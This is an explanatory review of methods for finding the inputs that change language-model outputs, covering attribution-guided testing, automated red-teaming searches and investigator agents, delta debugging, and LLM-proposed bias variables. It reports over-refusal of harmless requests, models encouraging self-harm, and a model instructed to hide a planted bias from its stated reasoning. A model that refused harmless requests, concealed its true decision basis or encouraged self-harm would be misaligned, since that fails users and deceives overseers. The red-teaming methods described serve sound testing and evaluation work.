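Testers can treat attribution scores as suggestions for what to vary. They score the parts of an input, edit the highest-scoring ones, check that the edit preserves the meaning, and see whether the output changes. This is a form of metamorphic testing, which checks whether a system's outputs for related inputs are consistent. It is useful when nobody knows the correct output, because testers only have to know how the two outputs should be related. CheckList's test of replacing one city with another is an example.

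Chen and Besenk (2026) tried this in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, using four small models, with at most 0.5 billion parameters, that classified movie reviews, news articles and software issue reports. They combined four ways of choosing words (occlusion, integrated gradients, a method based on the model's attention, and random choice) with five ways of editing the text, giving 20 configurations. Two of the editing methods used a larger language model to rewrite the text, either to weaken or remove a word or to add a distracting one. The other three were simple rules, such as deleting a word.

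A changed prediction counted as a verified failure only if the new text passed two automatic checks. The first estimated whether the original and new texts implied each other, and the second estimated whether the new text was still natural English. Deleting the word that occlusion ranked highest changed 17.6% of one model's predictions on movie reviews, but only 1.7% remained after the checks.

The main result is that the guided method produced 2.30 times as many verified failures as the simple rules. Verified failures made up 3.70% of the tests when occlusion chose the words and a language model rewrote the text, compared with an average of 1.61% for the three rules. But most of this advantage came from the rewriting, as a comparison with random word choice shows:

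| Edit | Verified failures, words chosen by occlusion | Verified failures, words chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| Language model weakens or removes a word | 4.63% | 3.91% |
| Language model adds a distracting word | 2.76% | 2.67% |
| Rule deletes a word | 1.70% | 1.26% |

With randomly chosen words, the two kinds of rewriting average 3.29%, 2.04 times the rate for the simple rules. Choosing words by occlusion instead gave a modest, statistically significant improvement when the language model weakened or removed a word, but no clear improvement when it added one.

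Rewriting is also slower, taking about 4.7 seconds per test compared with 0.2 for the simple rules. At these rates, an hour of testing would produce about 28 verified failures with guided rewriting and 260 with the rules. The rules' failures are probably less useful, though. Reviewers of 383 sampled edits judged that 74% of the language model's weakened versions were fluent and kept the correct label, compared with 19% of the simple deletions and 9% of the versions with a distracting word inserted at random.

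### Is "superb" a shortcut?

In one of Chen and Besenk's examples, the review "The acting was superb, but the plot was weak" becomes "The acting was good, but the plot was weak". If the model then changes its prediction from positive to negative, the test shows that the model relies on "superb", but not that this is a mistake. The word is legitimate evidence of a positive review, and a reasonable reader might also decide that the weaker version is negative overall.

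The automatic check that edits preserved meaning was lenient. It scored each edit from 0 to 1, and an edit needed only 0.08 to pass. One edit changed "It provides a fresh perspective" to "It provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective" and scored 0.65.

Chen and Besenk report that people agreed with the check on 94.7% of the edits it accepted. Their published counts give 73% as printed, and give 94.7% only if two column headings are swapped. Even if the higher figure is right, about 5% of accepted edits could change the correct label. Only 3% to 5% of tests count as failures, so a large share of the failures could be cases where the model was right to change its answer. People would have to review the failures specifically to rule this out.

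One of the more convincing discoveries is that a model changed its classification of a headline about European stocks when an edit removed "(AFP)", the name of a news agency. The agency's name has little to do with an article's topic, so testers could easily leave it off their list. Testers hope attribution will reveal inputs they might overlook, although a person still had to notice that "AFP", "AP" and "Reuters" are values of the same variable.

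One headline can't show how widely a model uses such a cue, but *ExSum* (2022) observes that people tend to turn explanations of single inputs into claims about the whole model. Ravuru and Srivastava run a quick check on existing data before they edit any text. If "AFP" usually appears in business news, for example, testers can collect articles on other topics that mention AFP and see whether the model calls them business news more often than it does articles without the name. Only cues that pass this check go on to a test with edited text.

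### Planted cues in X-rays and dog photos

The best-known test of whether attribution reveals unknown cues is *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained classifiers on X-rays of hands and knees and on photos of dogs. They planted a cue in the training images of one class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a model as defective if adding the cue to other images made it predict that class more than 85% of the time.

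Attribution for images produces a heatmap of the most influential areas. The researchers compared heatmaps in three ways, on a scale where values above 0.75 mean high similarity and values from 0.2 to 0.4 mean weak similarity. These are the results of four attribution methods for hand X-rays with the hospital tag:

| Measure | What it compares | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Known signal | The defective model's heatmaps for tagged images, and a map that highlights only the tag | 0.65 to 0.81 |
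| Cause for concern | The defective and normal models' heatmaps for untagged images | 0.35 to 0.75 |
| False alarm | The defective and normal models' heatmaps for tagged images | 0.51 to 0.68 |

Testers who already suspected the tag could confirm it by looking at heatmaps of tagged images. On untagged images, the heatmaps gave no useful warning, because a heatmap can't highlight a tag that isn't there. The short, formal loan application had the same limitation. Heatmaps could also mislead, since those of the normal model partly highlighted the tag even though that model ignored it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

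In another experiment, 200 people rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. About half of them had trained a machine learning model. The researchers told only some participants about possible cues. People who saw only the defective model's predictions gave it a median rating of 4, and people who also saw heatmaps gave it a median of 3, whether or not they knew about the cues. The median fell to 2 only among people who knew about the cues and used TCAV, which measures how much a model depends on concepts that the user supplies.

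The heatmaps gave some help to people who didn't know about the cues. Their median rating was 4 for the normal model and 3 for the defective one. Since 3 is the middle of the scale, they were more doubtful of the defective model but didn't reject it.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that heatmaps contain more information than people can see. They trained 100 defective and 100 normal models for each planted cue, using simple computer-generated images. They then trained a separate classifier to tell from a heatmap whether a defective or a normal model had produced it. On heatmaps from models it had not seen, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time for one set of images and 99% to 100% for the other, compared with 50% for guessing. On the second set, it was almost always right even for images that didn't contain the cue and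 came from unaffected classes.

The cue leaves traces in heatmaps even where a person would see nothing wrong. However, the classifier learned from 70 defective models that all had the same cue as the test models. Testers who don't know the cue can't build such a training set, so the result doesn't give them a way to extract this information.

Comparing many heatmaps is more practical. According to *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025), earlier researchers found unwanted strategies in image classifiers by grouping heatmaps with similar patterns, without first specifying what to look for. If the heatmaps highlight the same corner in hundreds of images, a person can check what is there. This works best for cues with a fixed position, which tone and length don't have.

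### Evidence from language models

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) planted particular words as shortcuts in the training data of text classifiers and checked whether attribution methods ranked those words highly. The best method depended on the task and the type of shortcut, so testers who don't know the shortcut can't tell which method to trust.

*Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 variants of attribution on models that detect hate speech, including Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers supplied a list of words that refer to race, gender or religion, then compared the attribution scores of those words with how much the prediction changed when they replaced one group with another, such as "Muslim" with "Christian".

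The better methods identified the affected predictions well. In one test on 4,000 predictions by Qwen3-4B, swapping the racial group changed the model's probability by an average of 5.02 percentage points in the half with the highest scores, and by only 0.09 points in the other half. Asking Qwen3-4B which predictions relied on bias worked much worse. It flagged only 86 predictions, and these were less sensitive to the swap than the rest.

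This is good evidence that attribution can show where a listed variable matters, but not that it can find unlisted ones. Testers who have the list can also swap the words directly. When Wang and colleagues tried to pick the fairest of several models, swapping the words in a separate set of examples predicted the ranking more reliably than any attribution method they tested.

They left out models that write out their reasoning before answering, because the attribution scores went mostly to the reasoning rather than to the text the models were judging. Many current models reason this way, so the results may not apply to them.

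### What does a score explain when a model writes text?

A classifier has one output to explain, but a language model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that attribution scores for language models have no fixed meaning until the analyst specifies five things: the number to explain (such as a token's probability), what to hold fixed, which output to explain, how the model generates it, and which parts of the input can receive a score.

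Suppose a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The words "Le chien est" help it predict that an adjective like "noir" comes next, so they can receive high attribution scores. Those scores are correct, but they don't show which English word led to "noir". To find that, a tester should hold the French words fixed and score only the English ones, which points to "black".

Nguyen measured the difference on 120 factual questions, using integrated gradients and an openly available model. When every token could receive a score, 29% of the total went to the model's own earlier words, 25% to the user's question, 10% to system instructions, and 36% to the tokens that mark the structure of the conversation. Excluding the model's own words changed about half of the five highest-scoring prompt tokens. Explaining a token's probability instead of its logit (the raw number from which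 the model calculates that probability) also changed the ranking considerably.

The scores were still informative. For 91% of the tokens Nguyen tried to explain, deleting input tokens in order of their scores affected the model's output more than deleting them in random order. The scores can therefore be a reasonable source of words to vary, as long as testers ask the right question.

Suppose the bank's model receives an informal application and generates "The applicant seems careless", then "Reject". An attribution for "Reject" may give most of the credit to "careless". If the testers hold the model's reasoning fixed and score only the application, tone may receive little credit, even though it led the model to generate "careless". To measure the full effect of tone, the testers have to rewrite the application formally and run the model's reasoning from the beginning, several times with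 each version.

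## Does automated red-teaming find the variables or only the failures?

Testers can measure the effect of tone by rewriting an application in formal prose, but only if they have already thought of tone. In automated red-teaming, a program first searches for inputs on which the target model misbehaves, and the testers then look for the cause.

### How the search works

Most automated red-teaming uses three models in a loop. A proposer writes an input, the target model responds, and a judge scores how bad the response is. The proposer then writes new inputs, usually variations on the highest-scoring ones. At the bank, the proposer would write sound loan applications and the judge would flag every rejection. Once the model rejected one long, informal application, the proposer would write more like it, even though nobody had listed tone or length as variables.

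People still affect what the search finds by writing the proposer's instructions, defining what counts as a failure and often deciding how the inputs should differ from one another.

In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured how the instructions affect attack success. They took five sets of instructions from real red-teaming exercises and had a model adapt each set to three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. They used all 45 versions with the same proposer and search method against five openly available models, making 22,500 attacks in total. Changing the kind of harm typically changed the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24, almost as much as changing the target model (1.31). Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they didn't, but with only five original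 sets, some other difference between them could explain the gap.

A search will exploit any gap in the definition of failure. Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) found in *WeirdChat* that their first judge for self-harm counted advice to apply ice to the skin as self-harm. They had people label the transcripts the search found, then revised the judge's instructions until its verdicts consistently matched the human labels.

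A search can also find the same failure over and over. *DDOR* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined the tests produced by ORFuzz, an earlier program that looks for harmless requests that models refuse, and found that 48% of them used the same instruction to repeat a sentence.

Rainbow Teaming (2024) reduces this problem with a grid that has kinds of risk along one side and styles of attack along the other. Each cell holds the most effective prompt found so far for that combination, so the search has to look for many kinds of failure. *CART* (2026) gives its proposer a longer list of things to vary, including the user's persona, the language and pressure from authority.

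*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated search that was required to find failures in each of six categories. The search found 47 vulnerabilities in an openly available model, while human experts found 12 with the same number of queries. It covered all six categories, but people had chosen those categories, just as they choose the variables for a covering array.

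### Investigator agents

Diversity doesn't always require a list. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained models to take a description of a behavior, or an exact text, and write a prompt meant to make a target model produce it. Their main target was Llama-3.1 8B.

They first collected the target's responses to many ordinary prompts, then trained the investigator to predict each prompt from its response. Next, the investigator wrote several prompts for each desired response, and further training favored the prompts that made the response more probable. This worked, but some investigators learned mainly to tell the target to repeat the desired text.

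To get more variety, the researchers repeated the training with a different reward:

reward = log p(y | x) − λ log q(x | y)

Here p(y | x) is the probability that the target gives the desired response y to prompt x, and q(x | y) is the probability that earlier investigators would have written that prompt. The number λ sets the size of the penalty for unoriginal prompts. Earlier investigators were very likely to write requests to repeat a text, so those requests now score lower. Later investigators found other strategies, such as opening with a table of relevant facts.

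With 25 attempts per behavior, the investigators got the target to support 85% of a set of common misconceptions and to show 81% of a set of behaviors taken from a psychiatric manual. Some of these successes are debatable, partly because Llama-3.1 8B was also the judge. One prompt is a first-person account of being bitten by a vampire, which the target continues by explaining how vampire saliva alters DNA. This counts as a false belief about vampires, but most readers would call it fiction.

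### Searching for rare behaviors

A search gets little guidance if nearly every score is zero. Suppose one prompt produces a harmful response once in 10,000 tries and another once in 1,000. The second prompt's rate is ten times as high, but a proposer that tries each prompt ten times will probably get no harmful responses from either, so both will score zero.

Schwettmann, in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk about work at the nonprofit lab Transluce, describes a solution called the propensity bound. A separate model proposes responses that show the behavior, and the search uses them to calculate a lower bound for the target. A bound of this type has the form

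log E<sub>p</sub>[s(y)] ≥ E<sub>r</sub>[log s(y) + log p(y) − log r(y)]

The judge gives response y a score s(y) between 0 and 1. The left side is the logarithm of the target's average score on a prompt. The right side is an average over responses from the separate model. The target gives response y probability p(y), and the separate model gives it probability r(y). If the separate model writes only harmful responses, in the same proportions as the target would, then p(y)/r(y) is 1/10,000 for the first prompt and 1/1,000 for the second. The bound then equals the true rate, and the search can rank the second prompt higher without waiting for the target to produce a harmful response. If the separate model is less accurate, the bound is lower than the true rate.

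Transluce's *WeirdChat*, released in July 2026, catalogs more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behavior in six openly available models. When asked for a ritual to seal a promise with a friend, one model described a way for the two friends to injure themselves. Another, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, answered an English question about an overcrowded lifeboat in Russian.

The lifeboat prompt has bullet points, tags around its sections and terms from moral philosophy. Any of these could cause the failure, alone or in combination, and Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet have a good explanation. In cases like this, the search has found a failure but not the variable that causes it.

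### Petri and Bloom

In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a tool for testing models in longer conversations. A person writes a seed instruction describing a situation to test. An "auditor" model then plays the user and simulates any tools the target model tries to use, and a judge scores the transcript.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) came with 181 seeds. Its developers recommend starting with a broad list of possible behaviors and drawing on real incidents, other research and conversations with colleagues, much as experts do when they list factors. They warn that Petri's scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because the absolute values depend on how many seeds give the target a chance to misbehave, which is "largely arbitrary". Adding seeds that tempt a model to deceive users would raise its deception score even if the model stayed the same.

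In May 2026, Anthropic transferred Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that develops evaluation tools, and connected it to a second tool, Bloom. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) designed Bloom to measure how often and how severely a model shows one chosen behavior. The user describes the behavior, and a language model writes the scenarios. According to Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, the user can also specify "variation axes" along which the scenarios should differ.

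With Bloom, testers don't have to write each scenario, but they still choose the behavior to test and can choose which factors to vary. If nobody lists tone as a factor, it varies only as much as the scenario-writing model happens to vary it.

### Irrelevant prompts that change the answers

In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that a search can find influences no expert would list. They looked for system prompts (standing instructions given before the user's question) that were unrelated to the task but still changed the target model's answers.

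A language model wrote 24 candidate prompts based on features such as a persona, a ritual or a tone of voice. A filter rejected any that contained task-related words, such as "equation" for math problems. The researchers tested the remaining prompts on sample questions, kept the best five and had the model write 24 variations of them. After three rounds of variations, they used a separate set of questions to choose the best prompt, then tested it on new questions.

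The largest target, Qwen3.5-27B, answered an average of 73.2% of questions correctly across seven benchmarks with these irrelevant prompts. It scored 59.8% with a standard instruction to reason step by step and 68.0% with prompts from a program that optimizes relevant instructions. The smallest target did slightly worse with the irrelevant prompts than with the step-by-step instruction. Other irrelevant prompts made models choose the first option, give wrong answers, or answer math problems with even or prime numbers, and they usually worked better than direct instructions to do so.

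Some of these prompts were more relevant than they sound. The researchers told the prompt-writing model to use themes of misdirection when they wanted wrong answers, and suggested themes of primacy when they wanted the first option chosen.

The accuracy results don't show which property of a prompt caused the differences, either. On grade-school math problems, Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy ranged from 47% to 83% across seven standard prompts. That range is surprisingly wide for easy questions, so some prompts may have helped by changing the length or format of the answers. The effects also depended heavily on the model and benchmark.

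### Shrinking an input that fails

Delta debugging shrinks a failing input. Testers delete part of the input and run the model again. If the model still fails, they keep the shorter version; otherwise, they restore the deleted part and try deleting another. When no deletion of the current size works, they try smaller ones. They stop when removing any single remaining piece would make the failure disappear, a condition called 1-minimality.

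Zhou and colleagues used this method to study why models refuse harmless requests. It isolated the word "kill" in the question "How do I kill a python process running in the background?", and the model answered when the researchers replaced "kill" with "terminate". Rewriting only the isolated words eliminated an average of 69% of the mistaken refusals across six models and two benchmarks.

The loan model is harder to diagnose. Suppose a search finds the 900-word application from the discussion of attribution, which contains 20 slang words. The model rejects it because it has at least five slang words and is at least 500 words long.

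If the testers delete either half, 450 words remain and the model accepts the application, so they put the half back. If they delete a quarter instead, 675 words remain and the model still rejects the application. With smaller deletions, they get to 563 words, then 507 and finally 500. If the slang was evenly spread, about 11 slang words remain. Deleting any one word now gets the application accepted, though confirming this can take about 1,000 more queries.

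The text stopped shrinking at 500 words, which suggests that length matters. If a single phrase or ten slang words had been enough to cause the rejection, the text would have shrunk to just those words. Those 500 words are not a list of triggers, though, because deleting different passages would have left a different 500.

### Why one failure has several explanations

The testers still don't know whether length is the whole explanation. Suppose the application also mentions the applicant's cousin. The rejection then fits at least three rules, and the testers need further edits to tell them apart:

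| Version of the application | If the model rejects informal, long texts | If it rejects all long texts | If it rejects long texts that mention a cousin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| Formal wording, cousin kept | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| Informal wording, cousin removed | Reject | Reject | Accept |
| Formal wording, cousin removed | Accept | Reject | Accept |

All four versions have 900 words. Editing the full application is better than editing the shortened one, which is no longer readable English and may confuse the model for other reasons.

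The last row shows how a careless edit can mislead. If the testers ask a language model to make the application formal, it may also remove the mention of the cousin as irrelevant. An acceptance would then fit two of the rules, but the testers might attribute it to tone alone. Even a careful formal version changes slang, contractions and sentence structure together, so the testers would need more edits to find out what the tested model treats as informal.

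Zhou and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their method. One request can contain several minimal triggers, but they report only one. The model may also refuse a fragment for a different reason than it refused the full request. For example, it might refuse the single word "kill" because it can't tell what the user wants.

Randomness also complicates delta debugging. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) points out that the classical method assumes an input either always fails or never does. Testers of a language model have to run each version several times, as with covering arrays, because a single acceptance is weak evidence that a deletion has removed the cause.

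### Searching for categories instead of single inputs

Comparing many failures can narrow down the possible explanations for them. In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) searched for categories of ordinary questions that often led to bad answers. One of their two methods collects the worst-scoring questions so far and has a language model describe what they have in common. The method then tests new questions that fit the whole description or only parts of it.

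They tested seven models against 12 principles, such as not being sexist. One of the categories they found involves an interaction between topic, language and format. Questions about the future of technology were much more likely to produce claims that AI would rule humanity if they were in Chinese and asked for an ordered list. A tester who varied only one of these three variables could have missed it.

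Of these methods, this one comes closest to finding variables directly, and testers can check its categories on new questions. But the language model has to recognize and name what the failures share, which may be difficult when they share a property such as a syntactic template. A shared property may also be irrelevant. If most of the bank's rejected applications mention cousins because informal writers talk more about their families, "mentions a cousin" could end up in the category without affecting any decision.

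Schwettmann describes preliminary work at Transluce that takes inputs found by a search and varies their features one at a time to see how each affects the response. This is the same kind of controlled test as in the table, and a person or program still has to decide what the features are.

### Failures that are easy to find and failures that are common

A search favors inputs on which the target fails reliably, which are not necessarily the ones that affect the most people. The overall failure rate is

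Σ<sub>i</sub> (share of inputs of type i) × (failure rate on type i)

Suppose one type of prompt makes a model fail 80% of the time but occurs in one conversation in a million, while another makes it fail 1% of the time but occurs in a tenth of conversations. The first causes 0.8 failures per million conversations and the second causes 1,000, yet a search would reward the first much more.

Chowdhury and colleagues estimated failure rates by generating many new responses to the prompts they had found. This avoids the circularity of using the same responses to choose a prompt and to measure its failure rate, but it estimates only the second factor in the formula. Schwettmann says such methods don't show how likely the situations are in the real world, and suggests measuring behavior on real user data or building realistic simulations of users.

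The result also depends on how hard the testers search. In *BLOOM-WILT*, Skapars and Manino (2026) tested how strongly a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, encouraged self-harm in 100 scenarios from Bloom. The average score was 23.5% with one conversation per scenario and 51% when they ran several and selected mainly for the highest score. It rose to 66% when the auditor could learn from earlier attempts, and to 100% when they also steered the target's choice of words toward the behavior. All four scores describe the same model, so none is its failure rate in ordinary use.

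### The threat-model coverage gap

Gaikwad makes a broader objection, disputing that automated red-teaming is making human testers unnecessary. Some readers drew that conclusion from several recent studies, which found that automated red-teaming discovers more vulnerabilities than people do, at lower cost. But the studies used benchmarks with a fixed threat model, meaning a list of the harms, attacks and situations to test, and a better search covers that list more thoroughly without adding anything to it. Gaikwad uses the term "threat-model coverage gap" for the difference between the people a threat model was written for and the people who use the system.

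His best analogy comes from cryptography. For about two decades, academic cryptographers judged systems mainly by their mathematics. In 1993, Ross Anderson surveyed fraud at cash machines and found that almost all of it came from faulty implementation and human procedures. Researchers later showed that attackers could also recover a secret key by measuring how long a computer took to use it. More work on the mathematics would not have revealed this, because computing time wasn't one of the variables mathematicians studied.

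Developers can add new harms to the list after users report them. Gaikwad thinks this helps, but points out that incident databases rely mostly on English-language news, so they tend to miss the same users that the original tests missed.

Gaikwad's argument is convincing for a search confined to a fixed list, but less so for automated search in general. Rahn and colleagues trained the model that proposes their categories on public collections of real user questions, and their search found an effect of Chinese although no one had specified Chinese as a factor. This only partly answers Gaikwad, because the search was limited to the kinds of questions in those collections and would still miss people who rarely use chatbots or who use them in languages the collections barely include. His own experiment also suggests that a person can choose the variable and leave the testing to a computer. Once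 someone had thought of testing other languages, translating the requests and running the whole test took about two hours on a laptop.

### What a single failure can prove

Defenders of automated search can reply that it doesn't need representative inputs to be useful. If a developer claims that a model never encourages self-harm, one real conversation in which it does so refutes the claim. Skapars and Manino argue that specific examples are also more useful than estimated rates, because developers can inspect them to find the cause and use them to train the model or a system that monitors it.

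This is a good reply as long as the example fits the claim. A meaningless string of characters that makes a model misbehave disproves the claim that the model never misbehaves, but it is weak evidence of how the model behaves with ordinary users, who would not type such a string. The judge also has to be right that the model failed, which is doubtful in the vampire example.

The reply doesn't help when a search finds nothing. The rule of three doesn't apply to 3,000 applications that the proposer wrote, because they aren't independent draws from the applications people send. The proposer may have varied only the loan amount across all 3,000.

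When a search does succeed, testers can combine it with a sample. Once the bank's testers have traced a rejection to tone and length, they can count how many real applications are both informal and long, which would be about 2%, without running the model again.

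## Can a language model propose variables that testers did not think of?

Testers can ask a language model which variables might matter and test each one with edited inputs, instead of searching for failures and then looking for their cause. *Biases in the Blind Spot*, the source of the example about the casually worded vacation loan, automates this process.

The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, on three kinds of decision: whether to interview each of 1,336 job applicants, approve each of 2,500 loans, and admit each of 1,500 students to a university. The models had to explain their reasoning before each decision.

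### From 30 inputs to a list of candidates

For each task, the researchers grouped the inputs into ten clusters by content and picked three from each. They gave these 30 inputs to o3, an OpenAI model, and asked what a biased person might pick up on when making the decision. For each candidate variable, o3 also wrote one instruction for making it more prominent in a text and another for removing it. The process produced 260 candidates for hiring, 256 for loans and 131 for admissions, many of them near-duplicates.

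Thirty inputs are enough to show common variation. If 10% of loan applications are long, 30 random ones have a 96% chance of including at least one. But if only one application in 1,000 has some property, the chance of including one falls to 3%, so o3 would usually have to propose that property without seeing an example.

More importantly, o3 produced its list without access to the target models' decisions, so the list depends on what o3 already associates with biased decisions, much as an expert's list depends on the expert's prior knowledge.

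Another model then followed o3's instructions to write two versions of each input, and the target model judged both. In one pair, a student with perfect grades and a modest test score was named either Christopher or Christina Taylor. Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected Christopher because of the test score but admitted Christina, describing her entrepreneurial spirit as "truly impressive".

### McNemar's test

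One such pair is weak evidence, because a model can give different answers to the same text. McNemar's test, which Quinn McNemar published in 1947, checks across many pairs whether decisions change more often in one direction than in the other.

Suppose a bank's model judges 1,000 applications, each in a formal and an informal version, with these results:

| | Informal version accepted | Informal version rejected |
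|---|---|---|
| **Formal version accepted** | 600 | 70 |
| **Formal version rejected** | 30 | 300 |

The model accepts 670 formal versions and 630 informal ones, a difference of 4 percentage points. In 900 pairs, both versions get the same decision, so the test ignores them. In the other 100, the formal version wins 70 times and the informal version 30 times. If tone had no effect, each would be equally likely to win, and the split would usually be close to 50–50. The test statistic is

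(b − c)² / (b + c) = (70 − 30)² / (70 + 30) = 16

where b and c are the numbers of changes in each direction. If tone had no effect, a value of at least 16 would occur about 0.006% of the time, so the p-value is 0.00006.

If the testers ignored the pairing and compared 67% with 63% as if the two groups were unrelated, the p-value would be about 0.06. This helps explain why the researchers reported 52 biases as significant even though the 95% confidence intervals of 17 of them include zero. They calculated the intervals with a method for unrelated groups.

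Random variation in the model's answers makes an effect harder to detect. If 300 decisions had changed instead of 100, split 170 to 130, the acceptance rates would still differ by 4 points, but the p-value would rise to 0.02.

McNemar's test also misses effects that cancel out. Suppose half the applications are long and the model follows the exclusive-or rule from earlier, rejecting applications that are informal or long but not both. Changing the tone then reverses all 1,000 decisions, 500 in each direction, so the test statistic is zero. Testers can detect such effects by counting all the decisions that change and comparing that number with how many change when the model judges the same text twice.

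### Testing many candidates

To limit false discoveries, the researchers used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of candidates. With 90 candidates, a candidate counts as significant only if its p-value is below 0.05/90, or about 0.00056. This is stricter than controlling the false-discovery rate, because it limits the chance of even one false discovery.

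To save money, they tested each candidate on about 200 inputs first and roughly doubled the number at each later stage. They dropped a candidate when a simulation gave it less than a 1% chance of ever becoming significant, and stopped early when the evidence was already very strong. Checking the results repeatedly gives chance more opportunities to produce a false discovery, so the early thresholds have to be much stricter:

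threshold = 2 × (1 − Φ(z/√t))

Here t is the share of inputs used so far, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and z is the value a result needs at the final stage. For 90 candidates, z is about 3.45. A candidate needs a p-value of about 0.000001 to pass at the halfway point, compared with 0.00056 at the end.

Early stopping cut the cost by about a third, but the whole study still cost about $5,000 in model usage fees, or $97 per detected bias.

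Such strict thresholds also make small effects easy to miss. With 1,600 pairs, a threshold of 0.001 and decisions that change in 20% of pairs, an effect must be about 4.6 percentage points to have an 80% chance of being detected.

This method would make the bank's original flaw much easier to detect. When sound applications are rewritten in both a formal and an informal tone, the decision changes for the 10% that are long, always in the same direction. When they are rewritten in both a short and a long version, the decision changes for the 20% that are informal. But the method tests one variable at a time, so its report would list tone and length separately. Testers would still have to find out that the model rejects sound applications only when they are both informal and long.

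### Which variables mattered

The 52 detected biases changed acceptance rates by 1.5 to 6 points, with an average of 3.4. Some of the 52 are variants of the same bias. For example, the method tested gender in the hiring task by changing pronouns, first names or phrases such as "male Director".

Forty-six of the 52 involve gender, race, ethnicity or religion. All the gender effects favored women, and all the race and ethnicity effects favored minorities. Testers concerned about discrimination would have listed these variables anyway, and o3's instructions were to look especially for factors that shouldn't matter, such as protected attributes.

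The other six are more useful as evidence that a language model can add to a tester's list:

| Variable | Task | Models affected | Increase in acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish ability | Hiring | QwQ-32B | 4.0 points |
| Correct English | Loans | Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.1 to 4.8 points |
| Formal tone | Loans | Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 27B | 3.3 and 4.4 points |

People could easily have named all three variables. The table therefore shows that the method can correct an oversight like the one the bank's testers made with tone, but not that it can find patterns people have no name for.

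The effects did not carry over reliably to other tasks. Formality, for example, made no significant difference in hiring. An evaluator who reused the loan factors in a hiring evaluation would test at least one variable that may not matter there, so it is better to generate a new list for each task.

A single run can also miss biases. When the researchers ran the loan test on Gemma 3 12B with five random seeds, they found a gender bias in all five runs, biases for correct English and formal tone in four, and a bias toward minority ethnicities in two. No bias changed direction between runs.

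### Planted biases

To check whether the method misses real biases, the researchers planted some in Gemma 3 27B. They told the model to approve or reject loans based on a particular variable, such as gender, and to hide this in its reasoning. They used 20 variables with two directions for each, which made 40 secret biases. The method detected 34 of them (85%) and got the direction right for all 34.

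This was an easier test than real use. The researchers instructed the model to "always" decide by the planted variable, which should produce a much larger effect than 3 or 4 points. They also took the 20 variables from the list o3 had already proposed, so the 85% measures how well the method tests a variable once it is on the list, not how often o3 leaves out a variable that matters.

### Variables the model mentions

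The researchers wanted to find biases that someone reading the model's reasoning would not notice. They therefore removed any variable that the model cited as a reason in more than 30% of the relevant answers. This is sensible for their purpose, but an evaluator choosing factors would want many of those variables back. Here are four that they removed from the hiring task:

| Variable | Effect on the interview rate |
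|---|---|
| Correct English | 21.5 points |
| Living near the job | 20.0 points |
| Willingness to learn | 18.0 points |
| International experience | 11.5 points |

All four effects are larger than any of the 52 that the researchers reported. Some of these variables may be legitimate reasons to interview someone, but an evaluator may still need to vary them.

The filter removed 59 of the 90 hiring variables tested on GPT-4.1. Another 25 had no significant effect, which left six. Grok 4.1 Fast often mentions an applicant's background, sometimes only to call it irrelevant, and the filter could wrongly classify such a remark as a reason for the decision.

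A smaller experiment suggests that the reported variables aren't necessarily the most influential. The researchers tested nine hiring variables on Gemma 3 12B without the filter or early stopping, writing the edits from scratch three times. The four variables reported as biases in earlier runs changed the interview rate by an average of 1.6 points, compared with 2.0 points for the other five, which included willingness to relocate.

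In the loan task, the filter removed about half the candidate variables before the researchers edited any applications for the target model to judge, so nobody knows how large those variables' effects were. Testers can turn the filter off, but they then have to run more tests.

### When an edit changes more than one thing

Measuring these effects requires edits that change only the intended variable. An edit is confounded if it also changes something else that could affect the decision. GPT-5.2 checked samples of the edits for confounding, and the researchers dropped a variable if more than a quarter of its sampled edits looked confounded. This eliminated 42% of the candidates overall and 65% of those for hiring.

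Resume length was especially difficult to vary. The researchers tried three ways of making resumes longer or shorter, and all three failed the check. The shortened resumes lost achievements and job details, so a model that preferred the longer versions might reasonably have been responding to the extra information. School prestige failed because some edits also changed the level of the degree, replacing a bachelor's degree from Harvard with an associate degree from a community college.

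This check prevents misleading results, but it can also exclude variables that matter. Length was dropped from the hiring study, but it may still have affected the models' outputs. If the bank used the same check, it might drop one of the two variables that cause its model's failures.

Some doubtful edits passed, including one for Spanish ability that added "Fluent in Spanish and experienced in bilingual education" to a teacher's resume, and so added work experience as well as a language. To see whether the models were responding to Spanish in particular, the researchers repeated the test with other languages on 200 resumes. Spanish raised the interview rate by 3.5 to 5 points in four models, while French and German changed it by between −2.5 and 2 points. Mandarin had a large effect on only one model. The researchers suggest that the models respond partly to ethnicity, but none of these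 differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The four models also didn't include QwQ-32B, where the researchers had found the original effect.

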